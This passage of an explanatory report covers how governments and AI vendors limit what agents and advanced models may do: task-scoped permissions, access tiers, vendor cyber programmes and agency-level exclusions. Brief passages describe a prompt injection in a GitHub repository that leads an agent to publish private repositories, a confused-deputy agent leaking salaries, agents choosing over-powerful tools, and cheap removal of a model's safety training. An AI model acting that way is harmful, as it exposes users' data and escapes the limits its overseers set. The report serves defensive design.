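Suppose the Velmark analyst may read and scan code for twelve hospitals and may also publish security warnings. Her agent's scopes let it read and scan code for the hospitals and for every ministry, but not publish anything. Its task is to check North Hospital's test copy. The intersection of her permissions, the agent's scopes and the task lets the agent read and scan only that copy. If the task were left out, the agent could also read and scan code for the other eleven hospitals. If the scopes were left out too, it could publish warnings in her name.

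### The confused deputy

Leaving out the user's rights creates a problem that the programmer Norm Hardy described in a 1988 paper, which *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) cites in its discussion of AI agents. A program on a shared computer had permission to write to the directory where the company kept its billing file. A user without that permission told the program to save some output under the billing file's name, and the program did so, destroying the bills. Hardy called the program a confused deputy because it used its own authority to do something its user had no right to do.

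*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) turns this into a test: an agent is a confused deputy when it can reach a resource that the user who started the task can't. For example, an agent that has access to the personnel database for administrative work may reveal everybody's salary when an employee without access asks for it.

In other attacks, the instruction comes from a stranger. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report of a malicious instruction in a public GitHub repository that led an agent to read and publish its user's private repositories. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, classify this as a form of the confused deputy problem, since the agent uses the user's authority to follow untrusted text. Checking the user's rights would not have helped, because she was entitled to read her own repositories.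 A token that could only read the repository she had asked about would have stopped the attack.

So the task is the most important part of the formula and the hardest to determine. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) makes an optimistic case for setting permissions by task. Organisations settled for roles because nobody could reset an employee's permissions for every task, but an agent's task arrives as text, and software can work out the permissions from that text, the role and the policy. Even a clever agent then can't misuse credentials outside those permissions, because it never receives them.

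However, an agent can often do the same task in several ways. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) imagine an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It can produce the report by processing the records locally or by sending them to an outside service, but the second option discloses them to another organisation. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) sought public advice on behalf of NIST on several questions, including how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict.

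Parkinson and colleagues propose giving an agent few permissions at first and letting it buy more from a budget. The extra permissions expire, and their price rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as private data, untrusted text and a channel to the outside world. The price is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of that combination the session already has. The multiplier is 1.5 when the session has one of the three elements and 3 when it has two, and the system always refuses the third. They have not yet tested this design, and an agent has no natural reason to save its budget.

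Agents also pass work to other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends that each new agent receive only the permissions its part of the job requires. According to *Bounded Agents* (2026), existing token standards can record who acted for whom, but they don't make the infrastructure reduce permissions at each step.

NIST hasn't settled these questions either. Its paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). The project has published a summary of them and is still inviting comments (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). An agency buying agents today can therefore build on older standards, but it has no finished NIST guide to limiting what those agents can do.

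### How much access goes unused

In practice, organisations grant far more access than anyone uses. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) analysed 789 open-source applications for AWS Lambda, a service that runs small programs on demand. Developers had granted the average application 418.75 permissions, but its code needed only 1.55. Slightly more than half of the applications had no excess permissions, so a minority with very large grants raised the average. Many developers of the applications in that minority had used a wildcard, a symbol that stands for every action of a given kind. One wildcard for Amazon's storage service grants 106 actions.

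The ratio of excess to needed permissions was 3.6 in applications where developers had written a separate policy for each function, and 95.9 where one policy covered everything. This gives some support for granting capabilities mission by mission, though the applications were public GitHub projects, not government systems.

Parkinson and colleagues cite a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. They also cite a vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used 1% of their permissions. Microsoft, which sold software for trimming permissions, published the same figure in 2023. Unused permissions may still be needed, as with a break-glass account kept for emergencies. *SkillScope* (2026) applied a stricter test to 68,312 skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code for agents, and confirmed excess privileges in 6,590 of them, or just under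 10%.

Access accumulates partly because nobody removes permissions that are no longer needed. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to agents' tools, notes that developers request more permissions when they add features but don't give them up when they drop those features. Providers can also widen access by accident, as AWS did in December 2021 when it added permission to read customers' stored files to a policy for its support service. AWS had meant to let the service see only descriptions of the files.

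Asking a human to approve each step doesn't help much. Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests. Some of those requests were no doubt reasonable, but NIST warns that people who see too many prompts learn to click "allow" without thinking. Agents also choose more powerful tools than they need. In one test with 544 scenarios, which Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 models did so in over 30% of cases.

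In 2019, an intruder obtained the credentials of a misconfigured firewall at the bank Capital One. The firewall's role could list and read stored customer files, which let the intruder copy data on about 106 million people in the United States and Canada. Although the misconfiguration let the intruder in, the role's permissions determined how much data they could copy.

### When the order comes from the top

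All these methods assume that whoever sets the permissions acts properly. Parkinson and colleagues state that their design does not cover misuse by the people who set the limits. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that President Trump set up on his first day back in office, showed how much depends on that assumption.

In Executive Order 14158, President Trump told agency heads to give the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records", as far as the law allowed. Under the Privacy Act of 1974, an agency may share a personal record with its own employees if they need it for their duties. Unions and state governments sued, arguing among other things that DOGE's staff had no such need.

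Routine checks can catch ordinary mistakes in access permissions, such as one at the Treasury. Officials there meant to let a DOGE-affiliated employee, Marko Elez, read a payments database without changing it. They told a court that they had discovered on 6 February 2025 that his account could also make changes, and that as far as they knew he had never used it to do so.

In April 2025 Ellen Hollander, a federal judge in Maryland, restricted the DOGE team at the Social Security Administration to anonymised data, and only after training and background checks. To see particular people's records, the team had to explain its need in writing. Her order resembled an attribute-based policy because it set conditions on the person seeking access, the record and the purpose. On 6 June the Supreme Court, with three justices dissenting, suspended the order and let the team have the records while the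 case continued.

All of this could have happened without a software failure. An administrator who adds a new user on the agency head's instructions is making an authorised change, and the system will then correctly allow that user's requests. The system can record the change and require a second official to approve it, but the agency head may be able to replace that official too. The team's defenders could reasonably say that an elected president's staff should be able to inspect the government's own records, and that a technician has no right to stop them.

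If an AI vendor switches on flaw-finding for a whole agency and lets the agency's administrators decide who gets it, the agency's leadership can order them to extend it to anyone. A cap held outside the agency would remain in place despite such an order, at least until someone with power over the vendor or the central office demanded that it be changed.

### What happens to the answer

Surapani and colleagues centre their analysis on the moment an agent calls a tool. This is a good point for a check because the call specifies an action and a target, and software can refuse it before it runs. Even so, *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes limiting the resources an agent can reach as more practical than limiting everything it might do.

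An access system has fewer chances to check how an agency uses a model. If an officer in Velmark's border police asks a model for a list of travellers whose journeys fit a smuggling pattern, the system can check his role, the source of the records and whether he has entered a case number. It can also check the list before he receives it, but it can't detect whether he then picks out a journalist's name and has her detained for what she wrote.

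Zhou and Zhang note that permission to read a document need not include permission to pass it on. Software can enforce this difference for an agent if everything the agent sends goes through a program that can block it. An official, however, can read a name out over the telephone. Copying between computers can also escape control. In January 2026 the Justice Department told the court in the Social Security case that members of the DOGE team had shared data through an outside server the agency had not approved, and that the agency could not establish exactly what was on it.

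An access tier is therefore most dependable when it withholds a capability completely, because the agency then gets no answers it could misuse. If the border police have a good reason to analyse travel histories, the tier can only limit which records they search and log who made each request.

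## Structured access: tiers for AI capabilities

A vendor can withhold a capability only while it controls the model. A language model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it as they please. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers keep the weights and let people use the model through a controlled service, which can allow some uses and block others.

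### What a hosted service lets a vendor do

In 2019, OpenAI worried that people would use its model GPT-2 for propaganda, so it published the model in stages, starting with smaller versions, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* from the British defence think tank RUSI. But the smaller versions were worse at everything, not just propaganda, and nobody could take them back once they were public. With GPT-3 a year later, OpenAI kept the weights to itself and approved the people and applications that used the model. It allowed some uses, such as picking keywords out of a passage, banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive cases one at a time.

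Shevlane argued that withholding part of the information about a model rarely works as a compromise. Because one chatbot's answers were often offensive, Microsoft researchers released it without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could either get no text or find substitute code online and use the full chatbot.

A vendor that hosts its model has four powers that it loses when it releases the weights. It can identify users by their logins and treat a tax office differently from a spy service. It can block certain requests or cap the number of requests. It can log what users ask and look for misuse. It can also revoke access for one customer, or for everyone if a capability turns out to be more dangerous than it seemed. Once the weights are released, users may also be able to remove the refusals trained into the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh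 and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, which has public weights, for less than $200 of computing.

Classified networks fall between these two cases, since a vendor such as Anthropic chooses who gets a copy of the model but can't monitor how those customers use it. Structured access may therefore work worst for intelligence agencies and armed forces, whose uses are among the most dangerous.

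### Differential access for cyber capabilities

Shevlane left open which customers should get which capabilities. Differential access, a 2025 scheme for AI's cyber capabilities, gives developers a procedure for deciding this. Its goal is to put defenders ahead of attackers, so developers must consider whom to help as well as whom to keep out.

The developer first rates the model on a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute, which runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). If the model scores 2 in one area of cyber work and 5 in another, the 5 counts. The developer then chooses among three approaches, or mixes them:

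- Promote access. For low-risk capabilities, the developer publishes the model or encourages defenders to adopt it, for instance with discounts.
- Manage access. For riskier ones, it checks who users are, gives trusted defenders more than the public gets, and monitors them.
- Deny by default. For the most dangerous, it admits a handful of vetted users, or keeps the model to itself and offers only the results.

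The developer sorts users by maturity (how securely and competently an organisation could use the model) and criticality (how much everyone else depends on the organisation). Every applicant should also meet a baseline that includes reasonable security and no history of malicious behaviour. Organisations that rate high on both measures, such as makers of operating systems, large cloud companies and government cyber agencies, come first. Power and water companies are critical but often lack skilled staff, so they need help as well as access. Independent security researchers are skilled but not critical, and they come next because finding flaws in shared software protects everybody who runs it.

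In one illustrative set of tiers, the top group can automate whole attacks with few safeguards. A middle group can write an exploit (a working method of using a flaw) to prove the flaw is real, but can't get a plan for attacking a named target. Everyone else gets the ordinary restricted model.

Velmark's cyber defence agency would be among the first to get access. Its tax office would be better served by the strictest version of the scheme, in which the defence agency runs the model and sends the tax office a report on the vulnerabilities in its filing system. The foreign-intelligence service is harder to place. The scheme's leading defenders include the American NSA, which both protects government networks and spies, and a rating for the whole organisation can't separate the two jobs. However, the scheme lets a developer lift a restriction for one justified use and end the access when the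 work is finished, which is closer to limiting access by mission.

The scheme's proponents list several research gaps, the largest being the lack of threat models, which are detailed accounts of who would misuse a capability, how, and at what cost. Without them, a developer can't easily justify any particular level of restriction. Most tests measure a model's skill at attack rather than defence. Nobody has worked out how attackers would adapt, perhaps by breaking into the approved organisations. Developers also need firm criteria for placing users in tiers, and classifiers (programs that judge requests) that can recognise dangerous cyber work. Vendors have since made some progress on both.

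### Tiers with a ceiling

Toh and Jain first sort models into three tiers, then set who may use each tier. Tier 1, for learning, consists of deliberately limited models that anyone may download anonymously. Tier 2, for research and business, requires identity checks and monitoring that tighten as capability rises. Tier 3 holds the most capable models, which vetted organisations may use for vetted purposes, under contract and with full records. The operator keeps the power to slow, patch, revoke or retire these models, and their weights are not available for public download.

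A system gets a provisional tier on each of four measures: its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the stakes of the field it works in (D), and its declared use and safety record (S). The highest one decides:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

Suppose Velmark's tax office wants an agent that looks for fraud for weeks at a time and freezes suspicious refunds on its own. It might rate Tier 2 on three of the four measures. But its long periods of delegated authority put it at level 3 of 4 on the autonomy scale, which pushes it towards Tier 3 on the remaining measure. The overall tier is the highest of the four ratings, so T = max{2, 3, 2, 2} = 3. If an official had to approve each freeze, the agent could drop back to Tier 2. The tier here depends on how the office uses the model as well as which office it is.

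The model also has a ceiling, C_max, above which nobody should build or deploy a system under any access rules. Below it, the breadth of access X runs from 0 (no access) to 1 (anonymous download) and must satisfy

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

where the limit B falls or stays level as capability, autonomy or stakes rise, rises or stays level with demonstrated safety, and reaches 0 at C_max. Velmark's spy service could not get a system above the ceiling however good its reasons were. A pure tier system has no such stopping point, because it can always add a higher tier for a more trusted customer. Toh and Jain place the ceiling where humans could no longer keep effective control. Their curves are illustrative, not measured, so a regulator would have to supply the numbers. They want regulators, such as national AI safety institutes, to run the tiers instead of vendors.

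### From Project Glasswing to a government-approved list

Vendors began restricting access to AI capabilities before regulators required it. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code.

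In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. It estimated that a major attack on most partners' code could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). This resembles the criticality test in differential access, and it assesses the organisation. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also gained access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). NATO's access does not show which of its offices may use the model, or for what.

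OpenAI chose wider access with more checks on individuals. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. The programme added tiers in April, and users in the highest tier could use a less restricted model for sensitive security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's much shorter access list.

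On 2 June the White House published an order that set up voluntary government previews of advanced models before release. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a general-use version of the same class. RUSI notes that Anthropic switched both off for every customer to avoid the difficulties of complying.

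Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved, about 20 at first. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not name them and said such a process should not become "the long-term default". The same day, the administration let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer of the two, remained unavailable. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that appointees were picking companies without any law, process or oversight.

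Lutnick's directive sorted people by nationality, which has little to do with who needs access. If Velmark's hospitals had relied on Mythos 5 that week, they would have lost access along with Velmark's spies.

These limits were short-lived. By 4 August, US agencies could use GPT-5.6 models through a FedRAMP-authorised edition of ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026). By November, Anthropic was offering a newer model, Mythos 5.2, to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

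### Admission rules in late 2026

In October Anthropic replaced its single level of verified cyber access with three, and said that Glasswing's members would move to the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms. The middle tier is for red teams, which attack systems, with permission, to find their weaknesses.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
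|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids |
| Applicants | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, now running late | None |

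A government red team applying for the middle tier must name its lead, give its approximate size and confirm that somebody with authority over the target approves each test in advance. It must also provide evidence of skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. The organisation must attest to background checks, controlled devices and strong login security. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier, so Velmark would need at least tacit American approval to test its own power grid with top-tier access.

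Some conditions apply in every tier. Nobody may use the models for extortion, election interference or damage in the physical world. Customers must normally let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days.

One reason for refusal in an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), also from October, was the risk that someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic was also more cautious about organisations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on or repurpose them.

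OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has had Blue and Red tiers since August (TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). OpenAI weighs each applicant's identity, trustworthiness, intended use, risk and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. A September agreement with GSA gives all levels of American government ordinary access with no licence fee, and gives public-sector cyber defenders additional support and access (OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*).

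To use the newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, an organisation needs membership of the top tier, Daybreak Red, and then a separate approval, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026). *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of customers had access at first. OpenAI trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set (OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*). This training is useful, but it is not a permission check like the ones in a cloud system.

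### What Velmark's agencies would get

The published rules leave room for judgement, so these are likely outcomes, not certain ones.

| Customer | Differential access | Toh and Jain's tiers | Anthropic's programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax office | Reports from a more skilled agency | Tier 2 for ordinary work | Defense Access for its security staff |
| Cyber defence agency | Direct access, among the first | Tier 3 after vetting | Red Team Access for a named team |
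| Foreign-intelligence service | Access to protect its own networks | Tier 3 if the regulator accepts the purpose | Doubtful, given the caution about intelligence work |
| Border police | Ordinary restricted model | Tier 2 for ordinary work | Defense Access for its security staff, but not for opening seized phones |

Anthropic's rules fit the cyber defence agency awkwardly, even though it seems the easy case. Approval covers work on an organisation's own code and systems. The agency doesn't own North Hospital's patient-records program, so it would probably need a second approval, of the kind Anthropic gives to security firms that work for clients. The agency's staff would run the model, and the hospital would see only the finished report.

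Anthropic's programme also doesn't cover one column of Velmark's grid, because it relaxes only the cyber safeguards. The company has a separate programme for the life sciences, but a border police force that wants to search millions of travel histories wouldn't apply to either and would use an ordinary model under the ordinary usage policy. The vendors' most careful vetting therefore covers hacking and biology but not this kind of mass search, the power that a government could most easily turn on its own residents.

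### What a finer grant would need to know

These programmes mostly admit or refuse an organisation, but not everyone in it has to be given access. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* describes how a customer's administrator assigns a programme to a particular workspace, a separate area with its own users. In the two higher tiers, only members of the team identified in the application may join that workspace. If the organisation exceeds its seat limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back under the limit. OpenAI's customers enable access for a user or a project, and in its coding app a user can turn on reduced refusals for a single request. For at least one model, requests sent through OpenAI's API get the standard safeguards by default, which is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to start from no access.

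What is missing is mostly the mission. Shevlane wrote that controls on use can govern who, what, when, where, why and how. Existing programmes ask a lot about who, and something about why. An approval email that one customer posted online says that Anthropic had adjusted its safeguards for "the cyber use cases you described" (Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026)). But such a description, like a role in a cloud system, doesn't record today's target. To let Velmark's agency test North Hospital's software and nothing else, a grant would have to specify:

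- the unit doing the work and the people in it who may use the model
- the program they may test, with proof that the hospital agreed
- whether they may only find flaws or also write exploits to confirm them
- who receives the results
- when the permission ends, and which official outside the unit approved it

A vendor may not want to hold this information, and the agency has good reason not to share it, because a list of the systems that worry a cyber defence agency would help an attacker. The number of decisions is also a problem. Monthly grants for twelve hospitals would require 144 decisions a year, and Anthropic is already behind on its two-week target for red teams. Velmark's digital ministry could instead check the details and issue a case number with an expiry date. The vendor's software would accept requests only under a valid number.

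For the foreign-intelligence service, the ministry might not be allowed to know the target either, so the approving official would have to be someone cleared to know it. The border police's grant would need different entries, such as which travel records an officer may search, for what suspected offence and on what legal ground, and a vendor has no way to judge whether such entries are true.

### Incumbents and slow queues

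In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described AI companies as a new centre of power because they help decide which defenders get the best tools. The first Glasswing partners were mostly very large companies. Anthropic's current rules let small testing firms without the usual accreditations qualify for the middle tier, but they need a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers. A new firm has to wait, while its established rivals can sell work that it can't yet do.

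Proponents of differential access reply that big suppliers should come first because their repairs reach everyone. A small hospital in Velmark benefits from a safer operating system even if it never uses the model. Glasswing's results support this argument, since its first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about two months. But the hospital benefits only when someone fixes a flaw and the hospital installs the fix, and Anthropic said in June that checking, disclosing and patching had become the bottleneck.

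Another reply is that the restriction is temporary. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Its record so far is fairly good. In April it chose its partners itself, but by October an individual researcher could apply for a Mythos model and hope for an answer in two days. Delay is still risky, because attackers can steal a model or use a freely downloadable one while defenders wait for approval. Anthropic itself expected other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months.

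Shevlane questions whether open release would spread power. Handcuffs are easy to buy, but they mainly help the police, who have the legal right to use them. Similarly, an employee can't turn workplace surveillance software on the boss. The argument is strong for Velmark's border police, who hold the travel records and would gain far more from a free bulk-data tool than any traveller would. It is weaker for tools that find software flaws, which a small company could use on its own code without any special powers.

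The vendor also has a conflict of interest, because some applicants will be its competitors. Under differential access, an independent body could vet applicants instead of the vendor, and Shevlane suggested a shared hub whose experts would set access rules for many developers' models. Toh and Jain acknowledge that their own tiers would concentrate capability in fewer hands, and say that generous access for researchers and auditors would reduce this problem but not remove it. RUSI objects less to tiers than to their lack of accountability. It asks who sets them, on what published criteria, and what recourse excluded parties have. Anthropic now publishes many of its criteria, and the recourse it offers is to apply to Anthropic again.

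## Drawing the line by agency

An agency limit makes access depend on which body the user works for. Anthropic and OpenAI already come close to this when they approve organisations for their cyber programmes. For a user u and a capability c, the rule is:

allow(u, c) exactly when agency(u) ∈ P(c)

P(c) is the list of agencies that may use the capability. The rule does not depend on what the user is doing, whose data she is using or who will read the answer. If Velmark's cyber defence agency is on the list for flaw-finding, this rule lets an analyst there use it on a hospital's software or a newspaper's.

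Granting access by agency, regardless of mission, is practical because a vendor often knows who its customers are but may never learn what they are working on. It still requires someone to write the list of agencies and a way to tell which agency a user belongs to.

### OpenAI leaves out the NSA

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI signed an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Three days later OpenAI said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services. Serving those agencies would require a new agreement, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

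The announcement quotes two new contract clauses. Both concern surveillance of Americans, and neither mentions the NSA, so the exclusion may rest on an assurance that isn't in the contract. Outsiders can't check whether it does. The Intercept, a news site, sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts and received more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The government had blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of the February amendment, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The government's lawyer later said that another of the OpenAI documents was not the final version, and promised the correct one without giving a date (The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026)).

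OpenAI runs the service itself, in the cloud, and says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. That gives it more control than a vendor that hands over a copy of its model. But it would probably have to rely on the Pentagon's account records to tell an NSA analyst from an Army analyst.

No breach of the exclusion has come to light, nor has a new agreement that would let the NSA in. A chip shortage may have helped prevent a breach. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* cites a May New York Times report that intelligence agencies had too few of Nvidia's newest chips to run OpenAI's current models.

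It is also unclear which bodies the exclusion covers. Half of the 18 organisations in the American intelligence community belong to the Pentagon. Four of those nine are agencies in their own right, including the NSA, and the others are the intelligence arms of the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force. OpenAI's phrase "like the NSA" may or may not cover those arms. Jack Teixeira's unit, an intelligence wing of the Air National Guard, would be a borderline case.

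The exclusion also covers only the intelligence agencies, while plenty of intelligence work happens elsewhere in the Pentagon. The Intercept found that the contracts all four AI companies signed in 2025 list intelligence analysis among the problems their models should help with. An officer on a general's staff can therefore ask an OpenAI model to interpret reports about a foreign army, but an NSA analyst can't.

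### Anthropic supplies the NSA

Anthropic ended up in nearly the opposite position. The Pentagon was removing Claude from its networks, but the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was negotiating to keep it.

According to The Decoder's summary of the New York Times report, the NSA's contract for Anthropic's Mythos model, then being finalised, barred the model from processing Americans' data. It also left out the "any lawful use" wording that had caused Anthropic's earlier talks to fail. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, personally approved the contract, and the White House wanted it to be a template for other companies. Mythos could run on the older chips the NSA already had, which gave the agency a practical reason to make an exception.

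Anthropic and the White House therefore set this limit over the objections of the department that oversees the NSA. It restricts both which agency may use the model and what data it may use it on. The NSA may use the model, but not on information about Americans.

The second limit is hard to apply. The NSA targets foreigners abroad, but some of them talk to Americans, so its intercepts contain Americans' messages too. If the clause means what the report suggests, the NSA would have to remove those messages before the model processes anything. It would sometimes guess wrong, because an email address doesn't reveal its owner's nationality. American law lets the agency keep some of these messages and, under certain conditions, search them, so the clause may bar the NSA from using the model for lawful work.

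Anthropic can't see what its customers ask on classified networks, so the NSA itself would have to enforce the clause. Neither side has published the contract, and the public doesn't know whether the final text kept the clause.

### Mythos reaches some agencies before others

Mythos shows how uneven access can become without a government-wide policy. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reports, based on two sources, that by April 2026 the NSA was using Mythos Preview, the flaw-finding model that Anthropic had given to a few dozen organisations through Project Glasswing. One of the sources said that others in the Pentagon were using it too. At the time, the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security.

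Other agencies had to wait. When they asked whether they could use the model, the White House's budget office said it was looking into the matter, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Agency technology chiefs still had no clear direction in June, Kelley and DiMolfetta reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026).

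One of those waiting was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian body that helps protect federal networks. Under differential access, CISA would have been among the first to get the model. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that it got full access to Mythos Preview only around 10 June. By then, an agency that spies as well as defends had had the model for about two months.

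The Pentagon, meanwhile, made an exception to its department-wide ban on Anthropic for one kind of work. In May it was using the company's Mythos model to find and repair flaws in government software while phasing out Anthropic's other products, according to Business Today's *Pentagon deploys Anthropic's Mythos AI cyber model* (2026). MeriTalk's *Pentagon CTO says Anthropic won't be DOD vendor* reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary, called this use "sort of a different category".

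### The June cut-off

The NSA then lost access to the newest version, apparently without anyone intending it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department's June order concerned only foreign nationals. The NSA hires only US citizens, but Anthropic shut down access for every customer, and some NSA analysts learned on a Friday in June that they would lose Mythos.

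According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, one person familiar with the matter said the NSA might still be able to use earlier models under prior arrangements. The agency's red teams reportedly could not use them, because their authority to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing.

The evidence for that explanation is thin. An editor at The Economist posted it online, citing one unnamed official. The explanation is also incomplete, since Glasswing began with Mythos Preview, which the order did not name. If the official was right, however, two teams in one agency had different access because they had obtained it by different routes, so the route mattered more than the agency.

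On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replaced the nationality test with a list of institutions. Anthropic could again supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption also covered their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". So for a few days he, rather than the vendor, controlled which agencies could have the model.

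The government did not publish the list. *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), by Protect Democracy, a group that has requested records about the episode, describes the organisations on the list as undisclosed. By the group's account, Commerce lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. Anthropic announced the change that evening, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

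In September the appeals court in Washington accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to the majority opinion quoted in Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). By then the NSA had already been through such a shutdown, which a government order triggered and Anthropic made wider than the order required. An agency's work is at risk if anyone outside the agency can change its AI limits overnight.

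Since the summer, access to Anthropic's models has varied by department. The Energy Department has bought Claude, and its top technology official says "everybody wants" it. The Federal Communications Commission ordered it in May and July. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) contrasts these purchases with a September post in which Michael insisted that the company was still a supply chain risk.

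Continued use inside the Pentagon needs an exception. A 6 March memo allows exemptions for mission-critical work "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*. It is not publicly known whether the NSA relies on such an exemption or on a separate contract, whether its red teams regained access to Mythos in July, or which version the NSA and CISA were using in December 2026.

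### Microsoft cuts off an Israeli unit

In all these cases the agency had broken no known rule. Microsoft faced a different problem in 2025, when reporters accused one of its customers of misusing its products.

The customer was Unit 8200, the Israeli military's equivalent of the NSA. In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled certain services, including some cloud storage and AI services, to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

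Microsoft did not read the stored files, because they belonged to the customer. It relied on its own business records, which supported parts of the newspaper's account, such as how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. Microsoft objected to a kind of use but could only switch off a set of accounts, so the agency limit was a crude way to enforce a rule about purpose.

Microsoft stopped providing those services, but the unit kept the recordings. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, well before Microsoft acted, and, citing sources, that it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. If so, the unit lost a supplier and some time, and the people whose calls it had recorded were no better off. Smith said that Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue, and other parts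 of the military remained customers.

A vendor's refusal has more effect when the customer can't easily replace what it loses. Large cloud companies all offer much the same storage. In the spring of 2026, Mythos had no close substitute that would run on the NSA's chips. Most AI capabilities probably fall between these two cases and become easier to replace as rivals catch up.

### A contract that forbids selective refusal

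Israel's government had prepared for this problem years earlier. In 2021 it signed Project Nimbus, a cloud contract worth about $1.2 billion, with Google and Amazon. A finance ministry lawyer told reporters that year that the companies could not shut down their services or deny them to particular government bodies.

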